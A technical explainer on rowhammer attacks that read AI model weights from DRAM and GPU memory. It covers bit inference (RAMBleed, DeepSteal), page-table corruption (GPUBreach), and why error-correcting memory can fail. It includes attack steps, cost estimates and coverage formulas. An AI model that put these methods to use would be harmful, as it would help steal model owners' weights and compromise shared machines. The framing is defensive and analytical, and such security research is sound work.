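# Defences against reading AI model weights through rowhammer: error correction, refresh and memory isolation

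## How can rowhammer read data it cannot access?

Rowhammer is a fault in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory in almost every computer. When a program rapidly opens one row of memory cells many thousands of times, cells in the neighbouring rows can gain or lose charge, which changes their bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The program does not need permission to access those bits. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) gave the first academic account of the effect in commercial chips in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, and within a year other researchers had used it to take over a computer.

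Most research on rowhammer concerns damage, such as a flipped bit in a password check or in the tables that record who may use which memory. The same fault also leaks information, because whether a cell flips depends partly on the data next to it. This matters to anyone who runs a neural network on a shared machine, because the network's weights, the numbers produced by training that hold most of what the model has learned, stay in memory while the model is in use. In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) used this leak to recover part of the weights of image classifiers.

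### Cells, rows and refresh

A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor, which is either charged or discharged, and a transistor that connects the capacitor to the rest of the circuit. A charged capacitor stands for 1 in some cells, called true cells, and for 0 in others, called anti cells. The cells form a grid. Cells in the same row share a wire called the wordline, and cells in the same column share a wire called the bitline. A row typically holds 8 KB, or 65,536 cells, and a bank is a large block of rows with its own read-out circuit. The 2 GB module that Kim and colleagues give as their example has eight banks of about 32,000 rows each.

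To reach any data in a row, the memory controller (usually part of the processor) must open, or activate, the whole row by raising the voltage on its wordline. Every capacitor in the row then empties into its bitline. Amplifiers at the end of the bitlines sense the charges, hold the values in a row buffer and write them back into the cells. All reads and writes go through the buffer until the controller closes the row, which it must do before it can open another row in the same bank. The shortest time between two activations of one row is about 50 nanoseconds.

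Capacitors leak, so the controller also has to recharge every row once per refresh window, which is 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4 memory and 32 in DDR5. Opening a row is electrically the same operation as refreshing it. Repeatedly opening a row therefore keeps that row's data safe but does not recharge its neighbours.

At full speed, a program can make about 1.14 million activations in one 64-millisecond window. Kim and colleagues (2014) needed only 139,000 to flip a bit in the most sensitive chips they tested. They found flips in 110 of 129 modules, including every one from 2012 and 2013, and in the worst module about one cell in 1,700 was susceptible. Repeatedly reading from a row that stayed open flipped no bits, which showed that switching the wordline caused the flips. Smaller cells have since made chips more vulnerable. *Fundamentally Understanding and Solving RowHammer* (Mutlu,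 Olgun and Yağlıkcı, 2022) puts the rowhammer threshold of the weakest chips at 4,800 by 2020, although that figure comes from hammering the rows on both sides of a cell and the 139,000 figure from hammering one.

In 2014, researchers could only conjecture why switching one wordline, the wire that opens a row of cells, disturbs cells on another. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) gives a fuller explanation, based on device simulations checked against real DDR4 chips. Defects in the silicon near an open wordline capture electrons. When the row closes, the defects release them, and some drift into the capacitor of a neighbouring cell and lower its voltage. A wordline that passes the cell on its other side has the opposite effect, because it pulls electrons away while it is open and some never return. Because of how manufacturers interleave the cells, a hammered row has the first effect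 on half the cells of its neighbour and the second on the other half. The older explanation, that hammering only drains charge, is therefore too simple. An attacker can still exploit the effect by testing beforehand which cells flip and in which direction.

In *A Unified Device-Level Physical Framework for DRAM Read Disturbance*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured sharp peaks of failures in the rows nearest the hammered one. They also measured a related effect, ColumnDisturb, which travels along shared bitlines and reaches rows far away, even in neighbouring sections of the chip. A defence that relies on distance alone may therefore not stop it. However, their tests ran for four seconds at 85 °C, compared with an ordinary refresh window of 64 milliseconds, and none of the work described here has used ColumnDisturb to read data.

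### Why a flip depends on the neighbouring data

Rowhammer can leak data because the errors it causes depend partly on the values in nearby cells. In 2014, Kim and colleagues filled memory modules with various patterns before hammering them. One module produced 112,123 errors when every cell held the same value and 1,318,603 when rows of 0s alternated with rows of 1s. In a module from another manufacturer, the two figures were 57 and 20,770. Both patterns put charged cells next to hammered rows, so hammering alone cannot account for the difference.

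The working rule in *RAMBleed* (Kwong, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) is that a cell that can flip tends to flip towards the value of the bits directly above and below it. Three bits in one column can be written as x-y-z, where y is a usable cell, meaning one that flips reliably under hammering and whose flip depends on the neighbouring data. In 1-0-1 the middle bit tends to become 1, while in 0-0-0 it tends to stay 0. In 0-0-1, where only one neighbour holds the opposite value, the cell flips less readily than in 1-0-1 but more readily than in 0-0-0, and an observer learns less than from 1-0-1. True cells follow the same rule with the values inverted.

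| Usable cell | Value the attacker writes | Bits above and below | Pattern | Usual result | Neighbouring bit inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti cell | 0 | both 1 | 1-0-1 | flips to 1 | 1 |
| Anti cell | 0 | both 0 | 0-0-0 | stays 0 | 0 |
| Anti cell | 0 | one of each | 0-0-1 or 1-0-0 | flips less often | uncertain |
| True cell | 1 | both 0 | 0-1-0 | flips to 0 | 0 |
| True cell | 1 | both 1 | 1-1-1 | stays 1 | 1 |
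| True cell | 1 | one of each | 0-1-1 or 1-1-0 | flips less often | uncertain |

In every row of the table with a clear result, the attacker's bit ends up equal to the bit beside it. Here, bit inference means using this pattern to read a secret bit by observing whether a usable cell next to it flips.

Kwong and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a bit flips if and only if both its neighbours hold the opposite value, but on their own machines this was only a strong tendency. Kim and colleagues had already warned that a flip can depend on several surrounding cells at once, some of which make it more likely and some less. *DRAMScope* (2024), a study of the inner layout of DRAM chips, found that a flip depends on the directly adjacent cell in the hammered row and, to a lesser extent, on the cells to the left and right of that one. RAMBleed assumes that each flip depends on the data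 in one column only, so if the side cells belong to the same secret, their unknown values should add noise to every reading. This noise would be unlikely to stop the attack, because the nearest cell still has the most influence.

### RAMBleed: reading one bit at a time

To exploit the rule, an attacker has to hammer rows that contain the secret, but the operating system blocks the attacker's program from accessing the victim's memory. The attacker can still hammer these rows because operating systems allocate memory in 4 KB pages, while the chip opens 8 KB rows, so one row can hold both a page of the attacker's and a page of the victim's. When the attacker reads their own page, the chip opens the whole row, including the page that contains the secret.

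Kwong and colleagues arranged memory so that two such mixed rows sat on either side of a third. The mixed rows, each holding a copy of the secret, were the aggressor rows, which the attacker opens repeatedly. The row between them was the sampling row, which belonged to the attacker and contained a usable cell in the same column as the secret bit. To read a bit, the attacker set the usable cell to the value from which it can flip, hammered the aggressor rows through the permitted halves, and checked the cell again. Nothing in the victim's memory changed, and neither program read the secret during the attack.

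The preparation takes much longer than the reading. Before any contact with the victim, the attacker hammers its own memory and notes which cells flip. On the test machine, a desktop computer with DDR3 memory and no error correction, this search found 41 flips a minute. A page has 32,768 bit positions, and the attacker can use each suitable cell to read only the secret bit at that cell's position, so the attacker needs many cells in different positions.

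Once the map was ready, the attack read a cooperative test program at 3 to 4 bits per second. With a copy of the secret on both sides of the sampling row, 90% of the bits were correct. With a copy on one side only, accuracy fell to 74%, because the unrelated data on the other side often produced a pattern like 0-0-1. The errors were lopsided. A cell that ought to have flipped failed to do so 15% of the time, and a cell that ought to have stayed put flipped anyway only 5% of the time. A flip is therefore better evidence than its absence. If 0s and 1s are equally common in the secret and the usable cell is a true cell, Bayes' rule gives

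P(secret bit is 0 | flip) = 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.05) ≈ 94%

P(secret bit is 1 | no flip) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.15) ≈ 86%.

An attacker can also reach 95% accuracy on the other value by reading the data again with cells that flip in the opposite direction.

The experiment on OpenSSH, which administrators commonly use to log in to remote servers, was more telling than the one on a cooperative test program, which is an easy target. The secret was the 2,048-bit RSA key that a server uses to prove its identity. The rate fell to 0.31 bits per second and the accuracy to 82%. Imperfect placement caused part of the loss. The victim's page landed where the attacker wanted it 83% of the time, so copies lay on both sides of the sampling row in about 69% of attempts and on one side in about 28%. In the remaining attempts, neither side held a copy and the reading was a guess.

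The researchers took 34 hours to find 84,000 flips. Only three-sixteenths of the positions in a page held key material, which left about 15,750 potentially useful flips, and most of those covered the same positions as other flips. The remaining 4,200 or so distinct positions covered 68% of the key material. Reading them at 0.31 bit per second takes a little under four hours. The researchers then reconstructed the entire key on a laptop in about three minutes.

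That last step was possible largely because the parts of an RSA private key obey known equations, so a computer can fill in missing bits and discard wrong ones. Weights obey no such equations, and an attacker who reads 68% of a model at 82% accuracy cannot calculate the rest. Models are also much larger than keys. Rakin and colleagues count 1,056 million bits in an 8-bit version of VGG-11, an old and modest image classifier. At 3 to 4 bits per second, reading all of them would take between eight and eleven years. RAMBleed as published was a threat to keys, and the attack on weights needed a faster way to read and a way to use a partial copy.

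Many memory controllers scramble data before sending it to the chip, by combining it with a pseudo-random mask. This does little to stop an attacker from inferring a secret through neighbouring rows, because adjacent rows usually get the same mask. A column of three bits is then either unchanged or inverted as a whole, and an inverted column, such as 0-1-0 in place of 1-0-1, is just as informative.

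Kwong and colleagues left DDR4 to future work. They expected no fundamental obstacle, provided that bit flips in DDR4 depend on neighbouring data as they do in DDR3.

### Page-table corruption: changing data first, then reading freely

The other way to reach secret data is to corrupt page tables, which is an older method and far faster when it works. Each program uses its own memory addresses, and the operating system keeps page tables that translate them into physical locations and record what the program may do there. These tables are stored in the same DRAM as other data. If a bit flip changes the physical location in one entry, the program's next access through that entry goes to a page that the operating system never gave it.

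Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's security team Project Zero, used this principle to build a working attack. An unprivileged Linux program flipped bits in page-table entries until it gained write access to one of its own page tables. It could then point its addresses at any physical memory location, which gave it "read-write access to all of physical memory" (quoted in The Register, 2015). The number of vulnerable machines is less clear. Seaborn and Dullien wrote that a subset of the laptops they tested showed the flips, while The Register reported 15 successful takeovers among 29 laptops, all with DDR3 memory.

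With page-table corruption, a single well-placed flip lets an attacker read a model's weights without inferring millions of bits separately. The attacker then reads at the normal speed of memory and without errors. Bit inference needs a usable cell beside each bit it reads, so the number of usable cells limits the share of a model's bits that it can ever read. Page-table corruption avoids this limit, called the coverage ceiling. Graphics processors also have page tables, so the danger extends to models that run on them.

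To read data this way, the attacker must corrupt the operating system's page tables. A bit flip in the wrong place can crash the machine, and a defence that detects or repairs changes to page tables stops the theft before the attacker reads anything.

### What both routes require

Both attacks require the attacker to run code on the machine that holds the secret, though the code needs no special privileges. Kwong and colleagues assume that the attacker's program runs under the same operating system as the victim, that the operating system works correctly, and that the victim leaks nothing through other channels, such as the processor's caches. Rakin and colleagues assume much the same for a shared server that answers queries to a model, and also that the attacker already knows the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement and sizes of its layers. Other researchers have caused flips from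 JavaScript in a web browser, and even with network traffic alone. But to infer bits, the attacker must also look at the sampling row afterwards, and someone who only sends packets has no obvious way to do so.

The memory must also be physically adjacent. For bit inference, the secret must be in a row directly above or below the sampling row, and preferably in both. For page-table corruption, the table must be beside a row that the attacker can hammer. Consecutive addresses may not be in adjacent rows, because memory controllers use formulas to spread addresses across banks, and manufacturers sometimes replace a faulty row with a spare one elsewhere on the chip. Intel, among others, does not publish these formulas, but researchers have worked out many of them. Alternating reads between two addresses take measurably longer when the addresses are in different rows of the same bank, and an ordinary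 program can time this.

Next, the attacker needs to know where the flippable cells are. Mapping them is worthwhile because they tend to flip repeatedly. Kim and colleagues repeated their test ten times on three modules, and between 73% and 78% of the cells that ever flipped did so in all ten rounds. The flippable cells overlapped little with those that lose charge fastest on their own, so a manufacturer who screens out naturally leaky cells does not remove the ones an attacker wants.

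An attacker who knows the map must still get the victim's data into the right physical location. Memory massaging does this by steering the operating system or a driver into placing the data there. RAMBleed relied on Linux's tendency to give the most recently released page to the next program that asks for one. An attacker who can trigger the victim's request, in this case by opening a connection to the server, can then predict where the data will go. Enough randomness in the allocation would make that prediction unreliable, but Kwong and colleagues doubt that it would stop the attack, since an attacker could open many connections at once and search for one whose data landed in a suitable place. An attacker targeting page tables can likewise fill memory with them and rely on chance to put one where the attack can reach it.

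Bit inference also requires the secret to stay in place for at least one refresh window. OpenSSH briefly keeps one copy of its key in a temporary buffer, but overwrites it too soon for RAMBleed to read. The attack instead targeted another copy, which remains for the length of a connection. Erasing a key immediately after use is therefore a good defence. An operator cannot do the same with the weights of a model that answers queries all day, because the model needs them for every query.

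A model's long stay in memory does give the attacker one problem, because weights that a service loads once and never moves stay beside the same few cells. RAMBleed, by contrast, had the server load its key repeatedly, each time next to a different usable cell. Kwong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could force such data out to disk and back to a new location, but they note that a standard Linux call that locks pages in memory would prevent this.

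### Whose bits flip

How well most defences work depends on whose data the attack changes. Page-table corruption changes data that belongs to someone else, while bit inference changes only the attacker's own data, which the attacker is already allowed to change.

Before RAMBleed, security engineers had little reason to worry about the second case. They treated rowhammer as a threat to integrity, meaning that it could change data without the owner's permission, and most of their defences try to prevent or undo such changes to a victim's memory. For example, a message authentication code, which is a short cryptographic checksum, would reveal a flipped bit in a set of weights, but it would not detect a bit-inference attack, which leaves the weights intact. Kwong and colleagues make the same objection to a scheme that separates the memory of the operating system's core from that of ordinary programs,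 because their attack uses one ordinary program to read another's memory and never crosses that boundary. Error-correcting memory has a related weakness, since an attacker may be able to tell that a correction took place without seeing the wrong bit.

Measures that prevent bit flips, such as more frequent refresh, apply equally to both routes, because bit inference needs cells to flip in the sampling row and page-table corruption needs them to flip in the page table. Measures that act after a flip must both repair it and hide it from the attacker.

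## What does it cost to read a model's weights from unprotected memory?

On a desktop computer with DDR3 memory, Rakin and colleagues took about ten days to read 90% of the most significant bits in a small image classifier's weights. The most significant bit has the largest effect on a number's value, and in an 8-bit signed weight it gives the sign. With those bits and about 4,000 labelled pictures, they trained a copy that classified 88.65% of test images correctly, compared with 93.16% for the original. DDR3 predates the targeted refresh that manufacturers built into DDR4 chips, so these figures are a reasonable baseline for judging defences.

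### Reading with a single copy

RAMBleed worked best with two copies of the secret, but PyTorch, the software library that ran the classifier, keeps only one copy of a model's weights. HammerLeak, the reading stage of DeepSteal, works with that one copy. The attacker gets a page of weights into the row on one side of the sampling row and puts a page of their own on the other side. If the usable cell in the sampling row can flip from 0 to 1, the attacker writes 0 into it and 1 into the neighbouring cell in their own page. This gives the pattern X-0-1, where X is the secret bit, and the middle cell should flip only if X is 1.

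This weakens the contrast between the two outcomes. RAMBleed compares 1-0-1 with 0-0-0, while HammerLeak must distinguish 1-0-1 from 0-0-1, a pattern in which some cells still flip. Rakin and colleagues treat the outcome as unambiguous. They report how many bits they recovered but no error rate, so some of those bits may be wrong. An attacker could probably reduce these errors by testing each cell beforehand and using only those that do not flip in the 0-0-1 pattern.

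HammerLeak makes up for this by reading in bulk. When one page of a sampling row contains several usable cells, one round of hammering reveals several bits. When two adjacent rows both contain usable cells, the rows can take turns as the aggressor.

The attack proceeds in rounds because a page of weights exposes only a few bits while it stays in one place. In each round, the attacker fills the memory until the operating system moves the weights to disk, then frees a chosen set of pages next to usable cells. The next query to the model brings the weights back into those pages. The attacker hammers, notes which cells flipped, and starts again with different pages. PyTorch arranges each layer's weights in a fixed order, so the attacker can work out which weight each bit belongs to.

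The test machine had 8 GB of memory, and about 11.7 million of its cells (0.017%) were vulnerable to rowhammer. About 71% of pages contained at least one vulnerable cell. Almost every page would have had one if the cells were randomly distributed, so they must cluster. The attack targeted ResNet-18, a classifier with 21 layers and 11 million 8-bit weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

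After 4,000 rounds, Rakin and colleagues had recovered about 90% of the most significant bits (MSBs), and at least 88% in every layer. They had every bit of 55% to 63% of the weights. The 4,000 rounds took 10.4 days when they hammered only the pages that could reveal an MSB, and 17.3 days when they targeted all bits equally. The faster method also recovered 68% of the other bits. Counting MSBs and other bits together, it read about 70 bits per second, roughly twenty times the rate RAMBleed achieved on its cooperative test program.

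The day counts are not entirely consistent. For all bits, Rakin and colleagues give 7.5 days for 1,500 rounds, 14.9 for 3,000 and 17.3 for 4,000. The two shorter runs work out to about 430 seconds per round, and the longest to only 374. The MSB figures scale evenly at 225 seconds per round, but elsewhere the paper gives 239 seconds for the hammering alone. The paper also lists the same day counts for VGG-11, which has twelve times as many weights and so should have more rows to hammer. The figures are probably right to within a quarter or so for ResNet-18, but may be far too low for VGG-11.

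### From scattered bits to a working copy

The recovered bits leave gaps throughout the model. Rakin and colleagues fill them by using the partly recovered weights to help train a substitute model, a copy with the same architecture as the victim.

Each bit the attacker learns, starting from the most significant, halves the range of possible values for a weight. An 8-bit signed weight lies between −128 and 127. If its most significant bit is 0, it lies between 0 and 127, and if the next bit is 1, it lies between 64 and 127. A low bit is of little use without the bits above it, so the attacker discards any low bit recovered without them.

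Training then minimises the usual error plus a penalty, which Rakin and colleagues call mean clustering:

E[L(f(x, W), y)] + λ · Σₗ ‖Wₗ − Mₗ‖, where Mₗ = (Wₗ,min + Wₗ,max) / 2

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label and f is the substitute model's prediction. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Wₗ is the weights of layer l, and Wₗ,min and Wₗ,max are the lowest and highest values the stolen bits allow for them. The penalty pulls each weight towards the middle of its range, Mₗ, with a strength set by the constant λ. For example, it pulls a weight known to lie between 64 and 127 towards 95.5.

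Weights with all eight bits known keep their exact values throughout training. Weights with no known MSB start at random values and carry no penalty. If training pushes a partly known weight out of its range, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of that range. For about the last 40 iterations, the algorithm drops both the penalty and the range limits so that the model can converge.

The attacker in these experiments also had about 8% of the victim's training data, which for CIFAR-10 was 4,096 labelled images. The table gives the share of test images that each model classified correctly.

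| Model | Substitute, architecture only | Substitute, MSBs after 4,000 rounds | Substitute, all bits after 4,000 rounds | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.68% | 88.65% | 89.15% | 93.16% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.59% | 89.42% | 88.02% | 93.11% |
| VGG-11 | 70.90% | 79.84% | 84.67% | 89.96% |

For the two ResNets, nearly all of the benefit came from the signs of the weights. The remaining bits added half a point for ResNet-18 and made ResNet-34 slightly worse, but they added about five points for VGG-11.

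Most of the improvement came after the first 1,500 rounds. At that point the attacker had roughly half of the MSBs, and the ResNet-18 copy reached only 77.0%, about four points more than a copy trained without any stolen bits. A defence may therefore not have to stop every reading, since limiting the attacker to half of the MSBs would have removed most of the gain in this experiment.

The stolen bits helped more in designing adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Rakin and colleagues designed these images using their copies and tested them on the victim model. It still classified 62.58% of the images correctly when the copy had been trained from the architecture alone, but only 2.21% when the copy had been trained from the MSBs. A partial theft may therefore give an attacker almost everything they need to fool a model.

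The attack looks less impressive as a way to get an accurate classifier. MixMatch, a method for training with few labelled examples, uses no stolen bits, yet it reached 93.2% accuracy with the Wide-ResNet-28 architecture in Rakin and colleagues' comparison, while DeepSteal reached 90.35%. They point out that an attacker could combine the two. On a set of German traffic signs, a substitute trained without stolen bits was already 98.67% accurate, so stolen bits could add almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they raised the substitute's accuracy from 32.81% to 59.8%, compared with 69.7% for the victim model. Stolen weights seem to help most when the task is hard and the attacker has little data.

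### A cost model for other machines

These results come from one machine with many usable cells. We estimate the time needed on other machines with our own simple model, built from the times that Rakin and colleagues measured for each step. Each round took a fixed 33 seconds to fill the memory (12 seconds) and release the chosen pages (21 seconds), plus an average of 239 seconds to hammer about 11,000 rows. The query that brought the weights back took less than a second.

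Time = rounds × (33 seconds + hammering time per round)

With 4,000 rounds this gives 12.6 days, about a fifth more than the published 10.4.

Now suppose that a machine has only a tenth as many usable cells. Each round reveals a tenth as many bits, so the attacker needs 40,000 rounds. But each round also has a tenth as many rows worth hammering, and the hammering takes 24 seconds in place of 239. The total comes to 26 days. With a hundredth as many usable cells, the attacker needs 400,000 rounds of about 35 seconds each, or 164 days. If d is the density of usable cells relative to the test machine, the formula becomes

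Time ≈ 11.1 days + 1.5 days / d.

The attacker needs the same number of readings however sparse the weak cells are, so the total amount of hammering stays the same and only the overhead of moving the weights grows. On this estimate, a chip with a tenth as many weak cells only doubles the attacker's time.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that every usable cell is equally reliable and that hammering a cell takes the same time on every chip. They are also based on the weights not changing during the attack, though some services retrain their models continually, and on nobody noticing that the model's memory moves to disk and back thousands of times. The last assumption is that the attacker accepts pages with the machine's average density of usable cells. An attacker who chose only the pages with the most usable cells would need fewer rounds, so 164 days is probably too high.

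But the model leaves out the search for usable cells, which would add to the attack time. If usable cells were a hundred times rarer, RAMBleed's 34-hour search would take more than four months.

### The coverage ceiling

If there are too few usable cells, the attacker cannot read some bits however long they wait. The operating system can move a 4 KB page but never rearranges the 32,768 bits within it. The attacker can therefore read the bit at position 500 only if some other page has a usable cell at position 500, and that cell is in a row next to one where the weights can be placed.

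If an attacker has N usable cells at random positions, the chance that none of them falls on a given position is about exp(−N/32,768). The largest share of a model's bits that the attacker can ever read is therefore

coverage ceiling = 1 − exp(−N/32,768).

A ceiling of 50% on the share of bits that can be read requires about 23,000 usable cells, 90% requires about 75,000, and 99% about 151,000. These numbers don't depend on the model's size, because every page can be placed on the same cells in turn. The bits that can't be read are therefore at the same positions in every page. With 8-bit weights, every eighth position holds a most significant bit (MSB), so the ceiling for MSBs is the same as for all bits.

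The formula fits HammerLeak's progress fairly well. To reach 90% in 4,000 rounds, each page of weights would need about 19 usable cells per round. The test machine averaged about 8 usable cells in the pages that had any, and a page of weights borders a row on either side, which makes about 16. At 19 cells per round, the formula predicts 44% after 1,000 rounds, and Rakin and colleagues report that most layers had reached about half by then.

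The formula fits RAMBleed less well. It predicts 92% coverage for the 84,000 flips in that attack, but the actual coverage was 68% because the cells shared positions more often than they would by chance. The ceiling in practice may therefore be lower than the formula predicts, and an attacker may need twice as many cells.

Applying this to newer memory requires knowing how common weak cells are. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of 33 flippable bits per million across 40 DDR4 modules. An earlier team measured this with Blacksmith, a program that searches for hammering patterns that get past the protection in DDR4 chips. The DeepSteal machine had 170 per million. The next table combines the ceiling with the cost model for a machine with 8 GB of memory.

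| Usable cells per million | Usable cells in 8 GB | Coverage ceiling | Estimated time to read 90% of MSBs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 (DeepSteal machine) | 11.7 million | almost 100% | 13 days |
| 33 (median of 40 DDR4 modules) | 2.3 million | almost 100% | 19 days |
| 17 | 1.2 million | almost 100% | 26 days |
| 1.7 | 117,000 | 97% | 164 days |
| 0.17 | 11,700 | 30% | out of reach |
| 0.01 | 690 | 2% | out of reach |

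The attack goes from slow to impossible as the density of usable cells falls from 1.7 to 0.17 per million. If cells overlap as much as they did in RAMBleed, the 97% in the fourth row falls to about 80%, so the attack can no longer reach 90% at that density. A machine with more memory has more usable cells at the same density, so its ceiling is higher. A defender who wants to stop bit inference by reducing flips therefore has to remove at least 99% of them, and more on a large server.

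Larger pages would also lower the maximum share of bits an attacker could read. Processors can manage memory in pages of 2 MB, each with 16.8 million bit positions. The 11.7 million usable cells of the DeepSteal machine would cover at most half of these positions. The actual share would be lower still, because most rows inside such a large page border only on the victim's own data. This is also an inference, and none of the work described here has tested larger pages as a defence against weight reading.

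### Reading bits on DDR4

The DDR4 row in the table is the most optimistic for the attacker, because not every cell that can be flipped is usable. Derya, Tol and Sunar (2024) found in *FAULT+PROBE* that the data in the aggressor rows affected which bits flipped on their DDR4 modules. But some cells flipped in the same direction whether the aggressor rows held 0s or 1s, so an attacker can't use them to infer the neighbouring data. The patterns that defeat DDR4's protection also open many rows, 15 in one of the paper's set-ups, so the attacker has to put more pages in the right places.

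Derya and colleagues used such cells to recover secrets by a different method. They placed the secret on the weak cell, hammered, and watched whether the victim's program failed. If the cell can flip only from 0 to 1, the secret bit was probably 0 if the program failed and probably 1 if it kept working through many attempts.

The attack targeted a 256-bit key that a web server uses to sign connections. The server checked each signature before sending it, a precaution its developers had added against an earlier rowhammer attack. When the check failed, the server broke off the connection, so the attacker could tell that the bit had flipped. The attack recovered 22 bits per hour and took about twelve hours to recover the key. Suitable pages were rare. In the most productive set-up, 29,085 pages had at least one flip, but only 685 had a flip that was regular enough and had few enough stray flips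 around it to count as reliable.

This method looks impractical for reading weights. At 22 bits per hour, reading the most significant bits of ResNet-18's weights would take 57 years. When Abumandour and colleagues flipped random single bits in the 8-bit weights of a ResNet-18, the median loss of accuracy was also zero, so a flipped weight rarely makes a service fail in a way that outsiders notice. However, an operator could accidentally reveal every successful flip to an attacker by having the service check its weights against a checksum and stop when they differ.

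### Models with billions of weights

ResNet-18 is tiny compared with a modern language model. In the DeepSteal experiment, hammering took about 0.09 seconds per weight. If the total time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 7 billion weights would take 19 years. Derya and colleagues cite a technique that hammers several memory banks at once and produces flips up to seven times faster. Even at that speed, the attack would take nearly three years, and the operator would have replaced the model by then.

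*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to an average of 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained it on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with 56.5% for the original. An attacker who reads only the MSBs, which give the weights' signs, also gets about one bit per weight, but this result doesn't show that the signs alone provide nearly the whole model.

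The comparison is misleading because Brown and colleagues started with all the weights. Their method groups similar weights and stores a short code for each group, so every stored bit describes the pattern that matters most. An attacker who uses bit inference cannot choose which bits to recover and gets whichever ones lie beside usable cells. Many language models also store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which the top bit gives the sign and the next several bits give the size, so knowing only the top bit does not narrow down the size.

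Brown and colleagues also retrained a model from random weights, and it scored 25.6%, no better than guessing. The architecture and a modest amount of data were enough for 72.68% on CIFAR-10, but they gave no benefit here. A partial set of weights would therefore have to supply all of the copy's ability. It is unknown whether 90% of the signs could do that, because Rakin and colleagues tested mean clustering only on image classifiers. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial theft is worth far less than a complete one.

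Bit inference is more plausible against fine-tuned models. Many companies adapt a language model whose weights are public using LoRA, which leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. *Kraken* (2026), a study of attacks that measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions, notes that a thief then needs only the new weights. The same is true for rowhammer. If a company added 11 million weights, as many as ResNet-18 has, reading their MSBs would take days or weeks.

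That works only while the additional weights are stored separately in memory. Operators can also merge them into the original weights, which changes many of those weights slightly. Most signs would then match those of the public model, so an attacker who spent years reading MSBs would learn little that isn't already public. Merging could therefore be an easy defence against bit inference, although the sources here include no test of it.

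### Complete models through page tables

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), where bit inference is even more limited. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced the first flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000, and found up to eight. Eight usable cells would cover 0.02% of the positions in a 4 KB page. *GPUThor* (2026), which introduces a stronger way of hammering, reports that four earlier GPU attacks yielded only tens of flips per bank. At 50 flips per bank, an attacker would need 1,500 banks to collect 75,000 cells. NVIDIA's driver also usually uses 2 MB pages, which multiply the number of cells needed by 512.

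Page-table corruption has no such limit. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) corrupted a GPU page table on the same type of card and gained access to all of the card's memory. They then copied the weights of language models with about 7 billion parameters, some 16 GB each, in about a minute and a half. That is roughly twenty million times faster than HammerLeak, although the time excludes preparation. They used the copies to identify each model's family and left rebuilding a working model to future research. An attacker with a complete copy could also compress it, as Brown and colleagues did, before sending it out over a network.

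For large language models, page-table corruption is the main danger, and bit inference matters mostly for small models and separate fine-tuned additions. The card in the *GPUBreach* experiments had its error correction switched off. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that rent out such cards with error correction off by default.

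## Does error-correcting memory stop the reading?

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which is common in servers, slows bit inference but does not stop it. The hardware repairs flips in the attacker's sampling row, but each repair delays the read, so an attacker who times the read can tell that a flip occurred. Kwong and colleagues read secret bits this way on a DDR3 server.

ECC is a bigger obstacle to page-table corruption, because it repairs isolated flips and normally halts the machine when it detects errors it can't repair. But *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, 2019) showed that ECC can still let corrupted data through on a DDR3 server, and *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed the same on DDR4 servers.

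### How a code repairs one flip and misreads three

ECC memory stores a few check bits alongside each group of data bits. The memory controller calculates the check bits when it writes the data and checks them when it reads the data back. The usual scheme, SECDED, can correct one flipped bit in each protected word and detect two flips. A toy version with four data bits and four check bits shows how the scheme works and where it fails.

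Number the positions in the word from 1 to 8. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 hold the check bits. The controller sets the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- Group A: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group B: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group C: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- Group D: all eight positions

The data 1011 becomes the word 01100110. When the controller reads the word back, it counts the 1s in each group again. To locate a single error, it adds 1 if the count in group A is odd, 2 if the count in B is odd and 4 if the count in C is odd. Group D shows whether the number of flips is odd or even.

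| Flipped positions | Word in memory | Groups with an odd count | What the controller does | Data the program gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 01100110 | none | nothing | 1011 |
| 5 | 01101110 | A, C, D | repairs position 1 + 4 = 5 | 1011 |
| 5, 6 | 01101010 | A, B | reports an error it cannot repair | none |
| 1, 3, 5 | 11001110 | A, B, C, D | "repairs" position 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 0110 (wrong) |
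| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 11001100 | none | nothing | 0110 (wrong) |

After three flips, the counts match those from a single flip at position 7 in a different valid word. The controller therefore changes a correct bit and passes on false data. Any two valid words in this code differ in at least four positions, so three flips can leave a word one flip away from the wrong valid word.

Real memory uses longer words, with 64 data bits and 8 check bits on typical DDR3 servers. The controller detects some sets of three flips. Engineers designed these codes for rare accidents, such as a cosmic ray hitting a cell, but an attacker who chooses which bits to flip can look for the sets that the code misses.

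### Where the code sits and what it reports

In a server, the check bits usually have their own chip on the memory module, and the controller in the processor does the checking. Many servers replace SECDED with a stronger code, known as chipkill or single-device data correction, that can repair any number of flips if they are all in one chip. Kamadan and colleagues confirmed this on an Intel server with up to five flips in one chip. Flips in two or more chips normally crashed the machine.

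DDR5 chips also have their own error-correcting code, called on-die ECC. Manufacturers add it so they can sell chips with a few weak cells, and *HammerSim* (2026) notes that they keep its design secret. The chip does not report the errors it corrects to the controller or the operating system.

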